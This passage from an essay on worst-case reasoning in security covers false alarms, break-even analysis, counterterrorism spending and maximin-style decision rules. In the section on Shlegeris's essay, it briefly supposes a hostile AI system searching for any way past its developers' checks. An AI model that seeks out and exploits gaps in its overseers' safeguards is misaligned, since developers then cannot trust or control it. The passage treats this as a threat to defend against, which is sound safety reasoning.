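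Maximum security is also expensive when the threat comes from people who hold the secrets, because checking on trusted staff costs far more than lengthening a key. Abelson and colleagues point out that Edward Snowden could leak thousands of top-secret documents because the US National Security Agency had trusted him to help maintain its technical security.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

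A cryptographer may assume that someone is always listening, without believing it, because she wants a method that also works in every easier case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that people who work on AI safety confuse several reasons for assuming the worst, and that each calls for a different reply when someone objects that the scenario is far-fetched.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
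|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for the failure | It would be a strange thing to happen by chance, but someone is looking for it. Show that nobody is, or that the failure doesn't exist or is too hard to find. |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | The scenario is typical, not extreme. We should argue about how common the bad possibilities are. |
| A solution to the hardest case also works in easier ones | It may well be unlikely, but a solution would be useful anyway, unless the assumption makes the problem impossible. |
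| Effort makes the most difference if things are worse than expected | I agree that it is unlikely, but this is where my work can do the most good. |
| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but there are many like it and we should try to eliminate them. |

He also mentions Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that people's plans are generally too optimistic. He doesn't reply to this separately, but the natural reply is to point to how similar projects have turned out.

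The first two reasons are the easiest to confuse, and Shlegeris says he did so himself until shortly before he wrote the essay. A hostile AI system would look for any way past its developers' checks, so blocking nine of ten ways might achieve very little. But the training process that produces the system isn't aimed at producing a hostile one. If half the systems it might produce are safe, the developers have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, and making hostile systems rarer improves that chance. Developers therefore need to ask whether any way past their checks exists when they are defending against a hostile system, and how common hostile systems are when they are trying to avoid training one.

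The fourth reason assumes that the probability of success $P$ rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as people make progress on the problem. The gain from a little more progress is then proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when $P$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. An optimist can therefore do more good by preparing for worlds that are worse than she expects, but a pessimist should work on worlds that are better than she expects, so this reason doesn't always favour assuming the worst.

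The fifth can be surprisingly strong. If there are 100 independent ways to fail and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%, even if nobody is looking for them.

Mary Phuong, whose comments Shlegeris includes, reduces the list to two questions, when we should believe that things will go badly and when we should concentrate on the cases where they do. The first two reasons are about belief, while the third and fourth are about how to direct effort and are much weaker grounds for requiring maximum protection. A researcher can reasonably spend a year on an unlikely case without thinking that everyone else should guard against it. One reader complained that the essay was a list without a clear thread and did not bring out any deep differences between the arguments. Phuong's questions partly supply that thread.

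### Turning a strong response against the defender

A defender who answers every ambiguous signal at full strength becomes predictable, and an opponent can exploit this. In the two-site game, suppose the guard always runs to whichever site has an alarm ringing. The attacker can then set off the alarm at the second site and take 3 from the first. If the guard had ignored the alarms and kept guarding the first site with probability 3/4, she would have lost only 0.75 on average.

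An opponent may be able to cause losses without attacking. If hoax calls are free and each evacuation costs the museum 20,000 in ticket sales, a director who evacuates after every call lets the caller decide how much the museum loses. Terrorists can similarly exploit costly government reactions.

An attacker can also direct the response at someone else. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that owners can paint on their valuables to prove ownership. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Arbital quotes, thought a better idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

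Abelson and colleagues raise a more serious version of this problem. They examined proposals, including one Apple announced in August 2021, for software on people's phones that would search for illegal images and report them. An adversary could send a victim a picture that looks innocent but triggers a report. People already harass journalists by sending them images of child abuse and then reporting the journalists, and automatic reporting might let them do this on a larger scale.

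Responding less strongly also has drawbacks. Human reviewers can catch false reports, but Facebook alone reported over 20 million suspected cases of child abuse images in the United States in 2020. Abelson and colleagues think that raising the threshold enough to make the numbers manageable without human screening would cause the authorities to miss most of the serious cases. A quick, simple check before the full response is often the best compromise, provided that a delay of a few minutes isn't disastrous. Automatic responses are safer when nobody can easily fake the signal. Hoaxers are little threat to an industrial plant that shuts down during an earthquake, as long as they can't tamper with its sensors.

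### Telling the two kinds of threat apart

Many places face both hazards and attackers. Governments sometimes plan for "all hazards", which means looking for protection that works in every kind of emergency. Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that this approach doesn't explicitly consider how a terrorist will respond. Someone who has to decide how much pessimism a particular threat deserves can ask:

- If we moved the protection, would the danger move too? A thief may go to the other site, but an earthquake won't. Sometimes the danger grows even though nobody means any harm. Ermoliev and von Winterfeldt note that levees can create an illusion of safety, so people build next to them and a breach then does more damage. In that case planners need to predict where people will build, and maximin is of little help.
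- Does anyone gain from the harm, and does he gain more as we lose more? A thief wants the painting but has no reason to burn down the museum. A spy who wants to copy an AI developer's model files may not want to destroy them.
- What can the opponent see and test before he commits himself? If he can try every window without anyone noticing, we should assume that he will find the weak one. If his first failure will get him caught, the rarity of the weakness is some protection after all.
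- Would our records still be a good guide after we changed the defence? Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B. The obvious response is to strengthen the defence against A. But skilled attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks, and unskilled ones nearly all of type B. Each group was actually about twice as successful with B, so driving them from A to B would roughly double their success rate.
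- Who can set off the alarm, and what does it cost them? If a stranger can do it with a phone call, someone should check the call before emptying the building.

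## Estimating what protection costs and what harm it does

Each time a hoax call empties the museum, the director loses 20,000 in ticket sales. Her security budget lists the alarms and the guards but not the lost tickets, although they are part of what her evacuation policy costs. A full estimate for any protective measure has at least five parts:

- Money to buy, staff, maintain and eventually replace it.
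- Delay, such as the time visitors spend queuing for a bag search.
- Lost benefits. If the painting stays in the vault, nobody can look at it.
- Protection withdrawn from other dangers. A guard who stands at the vault all night isn't checking for fires.
- Countervailing risk, meaning new or increased harm that the measure itself causes. A vault door that locks automatically could trap a curator in a fire.

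Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, put these into a single comparison. A measure is worth taking if

$$\Delta TR + AB > C + CR ,$$

where $\Delta TR$ is the reduction in the target risk (the danger that prompted the measure), $AB$ is any ancillary benefit, $C$ is the cost and $CR$ is the increase in countervailing risks. Guns for airline pilots might stop a hijacker, but one could go off in flight or a thief could steal it. Restricting information about dangerous germs might hinder terrorists and also make a natural outbreak worse. Ancillary benefits count too, as when a building strengthened against bombs also survives a storm. Stern and Wiener don't expect anyone to express all this in money. Some losses, such as restrictions on privacy and movement, may have to stay in words, and the purpose is to make sure that nobody forgets them.

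### The break-even probability

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can calculate $\Delta TR$, because it depends on how likely the harm is. But a planner can turn the problem around and ask how likely the harm would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost. This is the break-even probability:

$$p^{*}=\frac{C}{r\,L},$$

where $C$ is the cost per year, $L$ is the loss if the harm occurs and $r$ is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. If a measure costs \$100 million a year, the loss would be \$10 billion and the measure halves the risk, then

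$$p^{*}=\frac{\$100\text{ million}}{0.5\times \$10\text{ billion}}=2\%\text{ a year.}$$

The planner now only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 2%, which is often easier than estimating it.

The cost of a measure should include the risks it creates. Suppose this measure also causes ten extra road deaths a year, and she values each life at \$7 million. The cost then rises to \$170 million and the break-even probability to 3.4%.

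If she doesn't have a single figure for the loss or for the reduction in risk, she can work out the answer for several. For a measure that costs \$100 million a year, the break-even probabilities are:

| Risk removed | Loss of \$5 billion | Loss of \$10 billion | Loss of \$20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

If the cost is also uncertain, anywhere from \$50 million to \$200 million, the break-even probability ranges from 0.33% to 16%. An advocate can honestly quote the first number and an opponent the second. The measure is worth buying if the probability is certainly above 16% and not worth buying if it is certainly below 0.33%. Between those figures, the calculation doesn't settle the question, but it shows what to investigate. For example, if tests proved that the measure removes at least half of the risk, the top of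 the range would fall to 8%.

The formula can mislead when applied to a whole package of protection. Suppose the \$100 million pays for a basic system costing \$20 million, which removes 40% of the risk, and an upgrade costing \$80 million, which removes another 10%. The package breaks even at 2%, but the basic system alone breaks even at 0.5% and the upgrade at 8%. Requiring the strongest protection available means buying the upgrade, so the formula should be applied to the upgrade separately.

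Analysts can also easily overestimate $r$ when the threat adapts. A scanner that stops every bomb at an airport removes much less of the total risk if the bombers switch to trains. Stern and Wiener suggest that the train bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005 may reflect this kind of switch.

Break-even analysis can rule out a measure that would be worthwhile only if disasters happened every week, and show that a cheap precaution is worth taking even against an unlikely harm. But a planner with no evidence about the true probability can't use it to determine whether that probability is 2% or 0.02%. Unless there is a limit on $L$, the analysis also sets no limit on spending, because $p^{*}$ falls towards zero as the imagined loss grows, and eventually any expense seems justified. It also treats a 1% chance of losing \$10 billion as no worse than a certain loss of \$100 million, and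 many people would disagree if the larger loss would ruin them.

### Gordon and Loeb's 37%

A firm that can choose how much to spend needs to know the best amount, not just whether one measure breaks even. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a model of this choice for a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. Let $E$ be the expected loss if the firm spends nothing extra, and let $s(z)$ be the fraction of that loss that remains after it spends $z$. The firm should choose $z$ to maximise

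$$E\,[1-s(z)]-z .$$

It should therefore keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

Suppose the first \$100,000 a firm spends on extra protection would halve its risk, and the next \$100,000 would bring it down to a third of its original level. The fraction of the risk left after spending $z$ dollars is then $s(z)=1/(1+z/100{,}000)$. If the expected loss without extra protection is \$400,000, the best amount to spend is \$100,000, or 25% of that loss. If the expected loss is \$200,000, the best amount is about \$41,000, or 21%. If it is \$100,000, the firm should spend nothing extra.

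Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for the way risk falls with spending. In both, the best amount was always below $1/e$ of the expected loss, or about 37%. The mathematics behind this is short. Both families share the property that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. In symbols, $\ln s(z)$ is convex, so its tangent at the best amount $z^{*}$ lies on or below the curve. Comparing the two at $z=0$, and writing $x$ for the share of the risk that remains at $z^{*}$, gives

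$$z^{*}\le E\,x\ln\frac1x\le\frac{E}{e},$$

because $x\ln(1/x)$ is never more than $1/e$.

Without that property, the limit can fail. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a case that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's general conditions, yet the best amount to spend is close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing a technical condition about smoothness, he got it close to 100%. This can happen when every dollar removes about the same amount of risk until none is left. If a vault would end a \$1 million expected loss for \$950,000, and spending half as much would remove only half the loss, the firm should buy the whole vault. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with proving the 37% rule in full generality in 2012, but Willemson's case shows that the rule needs some condition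 on how risk falls.

The model also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses, and that it faces a single threat. It assumes that the firm already has some security, pays no fixed cost to add more, and doesn't change how often people attack by spending more. When the attacker also chooses how much to invest, the answer can be very different. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a risk-neutral defender may then do best to spend as much as the full potential loss.

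Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because risk-neutrality is unrealistic in those cases. The 37% ceiling therefore doesn't apply to the cases in which people usually invoke the maximum-security rule. The model still shows a risk of assuming the worst. In the second of its two families, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. With one set of figures, extra spending is worthwhile only if an attack would otherwise succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time, so a firm that assumed nearly every attack would succeed would spend nothing extra.

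### One percent as a certainty

American counterterrorism after September 2001 shows what can happen when officials focus more on the threat than on the cost. The journalist Ron Suskind gave the best-known description of the reasoning in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). He reported that Vice President Dick Cheney, discussing intelligence about Pakistani nuclear scientists in November 2001, said that if there was a 1% chance they were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

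Cheney was talking about how to respond, not what to believe, so his rule was a planning rule, like the maximum-security rule. But treating 1% as 100% multiplies the amount that seems worth spending by a hundred. If a measure halves the risk of a \$10 billion loss, a 1% annual probability justifies spending up to \$50 million a year on it, and a certainty justifies up to \$5 billion. A government that did this for every 1% threat would soon run out of money. Sunstein raises the same problem for maximin.

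A 1% chance of a catastrophe can still justify a great deal of protection. Stern and Wiener give the example of a 1% annual chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people, which is an average of 5,000 deaths a year. They would give it extra weight because people mind one huge disaster more than the same number of separate deaths. But this calculation depends on the probability, which the doctrine discards. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, Furedi sees the same change across Western societies, as people stop asking how likely something is and ask "what if" instead.

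### The Iraq war as a precaution

Stern and Wiener applied their comparison to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American and British governments justified mainly by the danger that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Both governments argued that waiting for proof could be fatal, and that Iraq had to show it had no such weapons. People who favour strong versions of the precautionary principle make the same kinds of argument.

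Before the war, the Bush administration was reluctant to name a cost but seemed to expect less than \$100 billion. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that the war would cost between \$99 billion and \$1.9 trillion over a decade. Most of the difference came from the length of the occupation and from oil prices, which might fall slightly after a short war but could rise sharply in a long one. He left out deaths, and he warned that advance estimates of war costs are usually too low. By June 2005 the United States had spent over \$150 billion on the war.

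This range is wide enough to change whether the war appears worth its cost. Stern and Wiener's imagined attack kills 500,000 people, a loss of \$3.25 trillion if each life is valued at \$6.5 million, the figure they use for Americans. If the war removed the entire risk for a decade, it would break even at an annual chance of attack of about 0.3% on Nordhaus's low cost estimate and about 6% on his high one. At a 1% annual chance, the war would therefore be worth its cost only on the low estimate. If it removed none of the risk, it could not break even at any cost. Investigators found no such weapons, and Stern and Wiener think it plausible that the invasion did nothing to reduce the danger.

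They also list harms that the war may have caused:

- Civilian deaths, with estimates ranging from about 24,000 by mid-2005 to 100,000 or more by October 2004, depending on the method.
- More recruits for terrorist groups, because of anger at the occupation.
- Less attention to Iran and North Korea, which were much closer to deploying such weapons.
- Less trust in the next warning, which might be correct.
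- The spread of dangerous materials. Iraqi authorities reported the theft of 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed.

The last of these is a particular problem for worst-case reasoning. If Iraq had really had the weapons and been willing to share them, an invasion would have given it more reason to hand them over and left more for thieves to steal. The countervailing risk was therefore greatest in the scenario that was meant to justify the war. Knowing that a threat is real doesn't settle whether to act on it, and Stern and Wiener add that uncertainty about a threat doesn't either.

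Stern and Wiener acknowledge that they wrote with some hindsight. They accept that a small chance of Iraqi weapons could have justified the war if officials had good reason to expect low costs and few side effects, but they doubt that anyone had studied these carefully. The benefits of the war were also uncertain. Davis and colleagues predicted large net benefits in 2003, partly because removing Saddam Hussein would save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year. They assumed that he would have kept killing at the same rate and that whatever followed him would kill nobody. Defenders of quick action might object that a full analysis takes too long in an emergency, but Stern and Wiener reply that there was time in the case of Iraq, because the two governments spent months on diplomacy first.

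### Was \$75 billion a year too much?

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) applied break-even analysis to domestic security. They estimated that the United States was spending \$75 billion a year more than before the 2001 attacks. They assumed that older measures and greater public vigilance had already removed 45% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 50%. They calculated how many attacks a year would have to occur without any protection for the new spending to be worth its cost. They did the same for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whose counterterrorism work cost about \$3 billion a year and which they credited with removing 90% of the risk.

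| Kind of attack | Loss from each | Needed to justify \$75 billion | Needed to justify the FBI's \$3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | \$500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | \$5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| September 2001 | \$200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | \$1 trillion | 1 every 7 years | 1 every 300 years |
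| Nuclear bomb in central New York | \$5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the extra \$75 billion was probably not justified, because nobody could plausibly expect so many attacks. They are more open to the FBI's spending, since some people might well expect an attack like September 2001 every 60 years. They also think hardened cockpit doors were worth the money, but that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme, reduced the risk very little. Comparisons like these are probably the best use of the method, because they don't require knowing how many terrorists there are.

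The figures depend heavily on the inputs. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, put the break-even point at more than four attacks a day like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. Their 2014 figures imply slightly less than one a day. The \$75 billion also leaves out nearly \$50 billion in other costs, such as time in airport queues, and \$10 billion that private companies spent. Including these would raise every figure in the third column by at least two-thirds.

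The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian research organisation where Mueller is a senior fellow, calculated that domestic counterterrorism spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost, if each life saved is worth \$15 million. Terrorists of all the kinds it counted had killed about a dozen people a year in the United States since 2001. This comparison is less fair than it looks because it counts only deaths, and Mueller and Stewart themselves attribute just \$20 billion of the \$200 billion lost in September 2001 to loss of life. The dozen deaths a year also occurred with the protection in place, so they don't show how many people would have died without it.

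Their verdict on the \$75 billion depends on the last two rows of the table. Someone who thinks there is a 3% annual chance of a nuclear bomb in New York, and that the new measures would halve it, should consider the money well spent. Mueller and Stewart think such an attack is very unlikely, but they base that view on their judgment of what terrorists can do, since the break-even formula can't be used to estimate the probability of an attack.

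### Deaths on the road

After the September 2001 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous for the same journey. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years, and estimated in 2004 that the switch had caused about 350 extra road deaths. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500 deaths, roughly six times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

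In a 2009 paper, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated that there were 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001, and as many as 2,300 in all. Their statistical model allowed for weather, long-term trends and other influences on road deaths. The monthly figure implies nearly three times as many extra deaths in the final months of 2001 as Gigerenzer first estimated. Nobody can identify which drivers would otherwise have flown, so each estimate depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the attacks. Stress or heavier drinking could also have caused some of the crashes.

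These deaths mostly show the harm done by fear rather than by protection. To measure harm from a security measure, a 2007 paper by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon took advantage of American airports starting to screen all checked baggage at different times, comparing those that had begun with those that hadn't. They found that screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6%, and estimated that the switch to driving caused around 130 road deaths in the last three months of 2002. At \$7 million a life, that comes to about \$900 million, none of which would appear in the budget for baggage screening. The fall in passengers is the firmer result because it comes directly from comparing airports. The estimate of deaths also depends on how many of the missing passengers drove, and how far.

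Stern and Wiener point out that security measures might instead save lives on the road if they reassured people that flying was safe or shortened the queues.

### The attack that never came

Defenders of the spending can reply that there were few attacks because the protection worked. In examining this argument, Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States that came to light in the twelve years after September 2001, in which the attackers killed 19 people. Some plotters wanted to topple large buildings or bring down the Brooklyn Bridge, but had nothing like the ability to do it. Officials often said that there were other plots they couldn't disclose, but when Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* asked for examples, even in general terms, she received none. Mueller and Stewart also doubt that security deterred many people from plotting, because there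 were few plots even in the months before the new measures were in place, and a determined terrorist can always find an unguarded target.

Their own assumptions let us check how far the low number of attacks is evidence that the spending was justified. If old and new measures together stop 95% of the harm by preventing attacks, 5% of attacks should still succeed. If there would otherwise be 300 attacks a year like the Boston bombing, 15 a year would succeed, or 180 over twelve years. The United States had nothing close to that, so attacks of that size can't justify the spending, however effective the protection was.

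Very large attacks are different, because we should expect a record without another September 2001 even if the protection was regularly stopping such attacks. Three every four years would come to nine in twelve years, of which the measures would let through 0.45 on average, so the chance of seeing none would be about 64%. But the defenders would then have to believe that the measures had stopped or deterred eight or nine of these attacks in twelve years, although none of the plots that became public came close to that scale. Nuclear attacks might be expected only once in decades, so we can learn almost nothing from twelve years without one.

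### Noticing what is missing

The burdens that protection places on other people are the easiest to leave out of an estimate. An airport's accounts show what it spends on screeners but not the hours that passengers lose, so a reviewer should ask who will have to wait, travel differently or give something up. She should also be suspicious of a single confident cost estimate for a project, such as a war, when the costs of similar projects have varied widely.

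Claims about the benefits can also hide the lack of a proper comparison. Schneier (2011), in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*, reprints Mueller and Stewart's list of ways officials had neglected probability, one of which was assessing relative instead of absolute risk. "This will halve the danger" could describe a fall from 2% to 1% or from two in a million to one in a million, and the second is worth far less. Changing the purpose after the money has been spent is also a bad sign. After investigators found no weapons in Iraq, the two governments gave much more weight to spreading democracy, a goal nobody had weighed against the cost of the war beforehand.

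Finally, people may argue only about whether the threat is real, as they did over Iraq. If the museum's trustees spend their whole meeting on whether a professional gang is coming, they will probably approve the vault once someone produces evidence of the gang, without asking what the vault costs or who will watch for fires.

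## Comparing maximal protection with the alternatives

Suppose the trustees ask the director to compare three levels of protection for a borrowed collection worth 10 million. Standard protection means ordinary locks. Graded protection matches the estimated danger, so only the best pictures go into strong rooms. Maximal protection puts everything in a vault. If the threat is low, only amateurs come, and they take nothing. If it is high, a professional gang takes the whole collection under standard protection, a fifth of it under graded protection, and a fiftieth under maximal protection. The director doesn't know which threat she faces, or whether the ground under the building will make protection cheap or expensive. The table gives her total loss, including the cost of protection, in units of 10,000. All the figures are made up.

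| Option | Low threat, cheap | Low threat, dear | High threat, cheap | High threat, dear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| Graded | 10 | 30 | 210 | 230 |
| Maximal | 40 | 400 | 60 | 420 |

If she knows that protection is cheap, the largest possible losses are 1,001, 210 and 60, and maximin picks maximal protection. If she also assumes the worst about the cost, the largest possible losses are 1,001, 230 and 420, and maximin picks graded protection. As in the earlier choice between an alarm and a vault, being pessimistic about the cost as well leads her to buy less protection.

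Minimax regret gives the same answer. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss she could have had in that state:

$$r(a,s)=\ell(a,s)-\min_{b}\ell(b,s).$$

The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Sinn (1980) credits it to Niehans in 1948 and to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. In the director's table, the smallest losses in the four states are 1, 1, 60 and 230, which gives these regrets:

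| Option | Low threat, cheap | Low threat, dear | High threat, cheap | High threat, dear | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 941 | 771 | 941 |
| Graded | 9 | 29 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Maximal | 39 | 399 | 0 | 190 | 399 |

If the collection is instead worth 100 million and protection costs the same as before, the largest losses become 10,001, 2,030 and 600, and the largest regrets become 9,761, 1,770 and 399. Maximal protection is now the best choice under both rules.

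We can work out where the answer changes. Let $H$ be the value of the collection. On bad ground, the gang's visit costs her $30+0.2H$ under graded protection and $400+0.02H$ under maximal protection. Maximin therefore prefers the vault if

$$0.18H>370,\quad\text{or } H>2{,}056,$$

which is about five times the highest price of the vault. Minimax regret needs a slightly more valuable collection, above 2,383. So pessimism about both unknowns favours the maximum only when the possible catastrophe is much larger than the worst cost of protecting against it. How much larger depends on what the cheaper option already achieves. If graded protection let the gang take only a twentieth of the collection at the same price, maximin would prefer the vault only above 12,333.

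In *Zasada ostrożności a klasyczne reguły decyzyjne* ("The precautionary principle and the classical decision rules"), Malinowski (2020) compares them using a hypothetical European ban on genetically modified food. The ban costs €100 million whether or not the food is dangerous. Allowing the food costs nothing if it is safe and €100 billion if it isn't. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend the ban, as does treating the two states as equally likely. But the table treats the ban's cost as known, so readers can easily miss that the ban could turn out to be expensive, for example if harvests fail and a modified crop would have survived. Malinowski concludes that the precautionary principle doesn't reduce to any of the classical rules. His version applies only to dangers that society finds unacceptable, whereas anyone can apply maximin to any table of outcomes.

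### What the two cautious rules get wrong

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. With the 100 million collection, it would still choose the vault if the vault's loss when the threat is low and protection is cheap rose from 40 to 599. Luce and Raiffa give an example in which one option yields either 0 or 100 and another always yields 1. Maximin chooses the certain 1, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. This caution is easier to justify when the threat comes from an adversary who adapts than when it comes from the weather.

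Losses that the choice doesn't affect can also change which option maximin selects. In the example of the 10 million collection, suppose that protection will be cheap and the threat high only in a recession, when builders need work and more people turn to theft. In that state the museum will also lose 300 in ticket sales, whatever the director buys. The largest losses are now 1,301, 510 and 420, so maximin now selects the vault instead of graded protection, although the lost ticket sales are the same for all three options. The director would then spend more on security because of a loss that security can't prevent, though a pessimist could defend the switch by saying that the recession has become the state to prepare for.

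Minimax regret avoids this problem, since the ticket sales cancel out when she compares options within a state. Its weakness is that adding an option can reverse her choice between the old ones. Suppose the collection is worth 22 million. The largest regret is 366 for graded protection and 399 for maximal protection (the vault), so she chooses graded. A salesman then offers an underground store that nobody can break into, which costs 40 if digging is cheap and 900 if it isn't. The store's largest regret is 899, so she turns it down. But in the state with a high threat and cheap protection, the store would have cost only 40, and the smallest loss before was the vault's 84. Graded protection's regret in that state therefore rises from 366 to 410, while the vault's largest regret stays at 399, so adding the store makes her switch to the vault.

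The statistician Herman Chernoff, whom Luce and Raiffa quote, thought this a very serious objection. He also doubted that differences in utility measure anything one could call regret. An obvious repair, comparing only two options at a time, can produce a cycle. Luce and Raiffa construct three options of which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

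A new option can sometimes be a good reason to change one's mind. In another of their examples, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. He then learns from the waiter that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. He hates both, but he switches to steak because a chef who serves them probably knows how to cook a steak. The director might likewise infer from the salesman's offer that other museums have needed an underground store. She would then have learned something about the threat and should revise the states in her table. The objection still applies if she learns nothing from the new option.

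### Treating every state as equally likely

Equal weighting gives each of $n$ states a probability of $1/n$ and picks the option with the smallest average loss. For the 10 million collection, the averages are 501 for standard protection, 120 for graded and 230 for maximal, so it picks graded protection. For the 100 million collection, the averages are 5,001, 1,020 and 320, so it picks maximal protection.

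Unlike maximin, this rule takes every outcome into account. Sinn defends it as the sensible response to complete ignorance. In the more popular approach, a person supplies her own probabilities and minimises her expected loss. He objects that this approach doesn't specify which probabilities she should use.

But the result of equal weighting depends on how the director divides the states. Suppose a geologist points out that the ground could be chalk, clay, gravel, sand, rock or old mine workings, and that protection is expensive only in mine workings. If she gives all six equal weight, the averages for the 10 million collection become 501, about 113 and 110, so she now chooses the vault under this rule. Her choice has changed because the kinds of ground where protection is cheap are listed separately, although she has learned nothing about which kind is there.

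When a quantity can take any value in a range, there may be no natural list of possibilities. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, a web page on maximin and its rivals, gives the example of a cube in a closed safe, with sides between 3 and 5 cm. If every length is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the side is shorter than 4 cm. But the volume lies between 27 and 125 cubic centimetres, and if every volume is equally likely, the chance is only about 38%. We could pick one quantity and work out the others from it, but the rule gives no basis for the choice.

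A defender can answer that nobody has to find the states equally likely under every description. The director might say that cheap and expensive ground seem equally likely to her, but that the geologist's six kinds of ground don't. This is reasonable, but it means she is relying on her own judgment of the probabilities and isn't completely ignorant of them.

### Mixing the best case with the worst

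The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism in 1951. His rule gives an option's worst outcome a weight $\alpha$ and its best outcome the remaining weight. For losses, the score is

$$\alpha\,\max_{s}\ell(a,s)+(1-\alpha)\min_{s}\ell(a,s),$$

and the lowest score wins. With $\alpha=1$ this is maximin, and with $\alpha=0$ it looks only at the best case. Writers differ about which outcome gets $\alpha$, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) describes it as the weight on the worst case but attaches it to the best case in the formula that follows. Anyone who borrows a value of $\alpha$ should check which convention it belongs to.

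Luce and Raiffa suggest finding $\alpha$ from a simple choice. Suppose an option will lose either 100 or nothing, and the director would accept a certain loss of up to 30 to avoid it. Her $\alpha$ is then 0.3, and she can use that value in harder problems.

For the 10 million collection, graded protection has both a better best case and a better worst case than the vault, so the rule selects it at every value of $\alpha$. For the 100 million collection, the scores are $10+2{,}020\alpha$ for graded protection and $40+560\alpha$ for the vault, so the vault's score is lower, and therefore better, if $\alpha$ is above about 0.02. The rule hardly moderates pessimism when one outcome is enormous, since a director who gives the worst case a weight of only 3% would still buy the vault.

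The rule also ignores everything between the two extremes. If one alarm fails in one of a hundred possible states and another fails in the other 99, with the same loss from each failure, the rule treats them as equally good. Most people would prefer the first, but Hurwicz could reply that this preference assumes the 99 states are together more likely than the single one, which someone who is completely ignorant has no basis for assuming.

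He had a proof on his side. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, helped him simplify it, and the later version is in Arrow and Hurwicz (2011), *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, the online edition of an appendix to a much older book. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simple version with four conditions:

- Preferences are consistent, so if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
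- An option that does at least as well in every state is at least as good, and one that does better in every state is better.
- It doesn't matter which state has which outcome.
- If two options don't distinguish between two states, merging those states doesn't change the preference between them.

Suppose option A loses 0, 0 and 100 in three possible states, and option B loses 100, 100 and 0. Each option loses the same amount in the first state as in the second, so we can merge those two states. Option A now loses 0 and 100, and option B loses 100 and 0. The options differ only in how the states are labeled, so they are equally good. Losing 100 in one of three states is therefore no better than losing it in two. An option that loses 0, 50 and 100 lies between these cases, so it must be equally good. The same argument works for any middle value, so only the best and worst outcomes can matter.

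These conditions are close to contradicting one another, though they look harmless. Most people would add that an option should be preferred if it is never worse and sometimes better. Losing 0, 0 and 100 is then better than losing 0, 100 and 100, but by the argument above they are equally good. I think a reader who commented on the 2020 post drew the right lesson, that someone who refuses to assign probabilities to states has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

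### Using rough probabilities

If the director does have probabilities, she can choose the option with the smallest expected loss. Let $q$ be the chance of a high threat and $p$ the chance that protection is dear. The expected losses for the 10 million collection are

$$1+1000q,\qquad 10+20p+200q,\qquad 40+360p+20q$$

for standard, graded and maximal protection. If she is sure that protection is cheap, the vault beats graded protection when $q$ is above 1/6, which is the break-even probability of moving up from one to the other. If cheap and dear are equally likely, the vault isn't worth buying even if the gang is certain to come, because it loses 240 on average and graded protection 220.

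Under bounded uncertainty, she knows only ranges for $p$ and $q$. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give a rule for this case. Let $C$ be the set of probabilities that she considers, $u$ the utility of an outcome and $f$ an option. The rule is to choose the option with the highest value of

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u\circ f\,dP,$$

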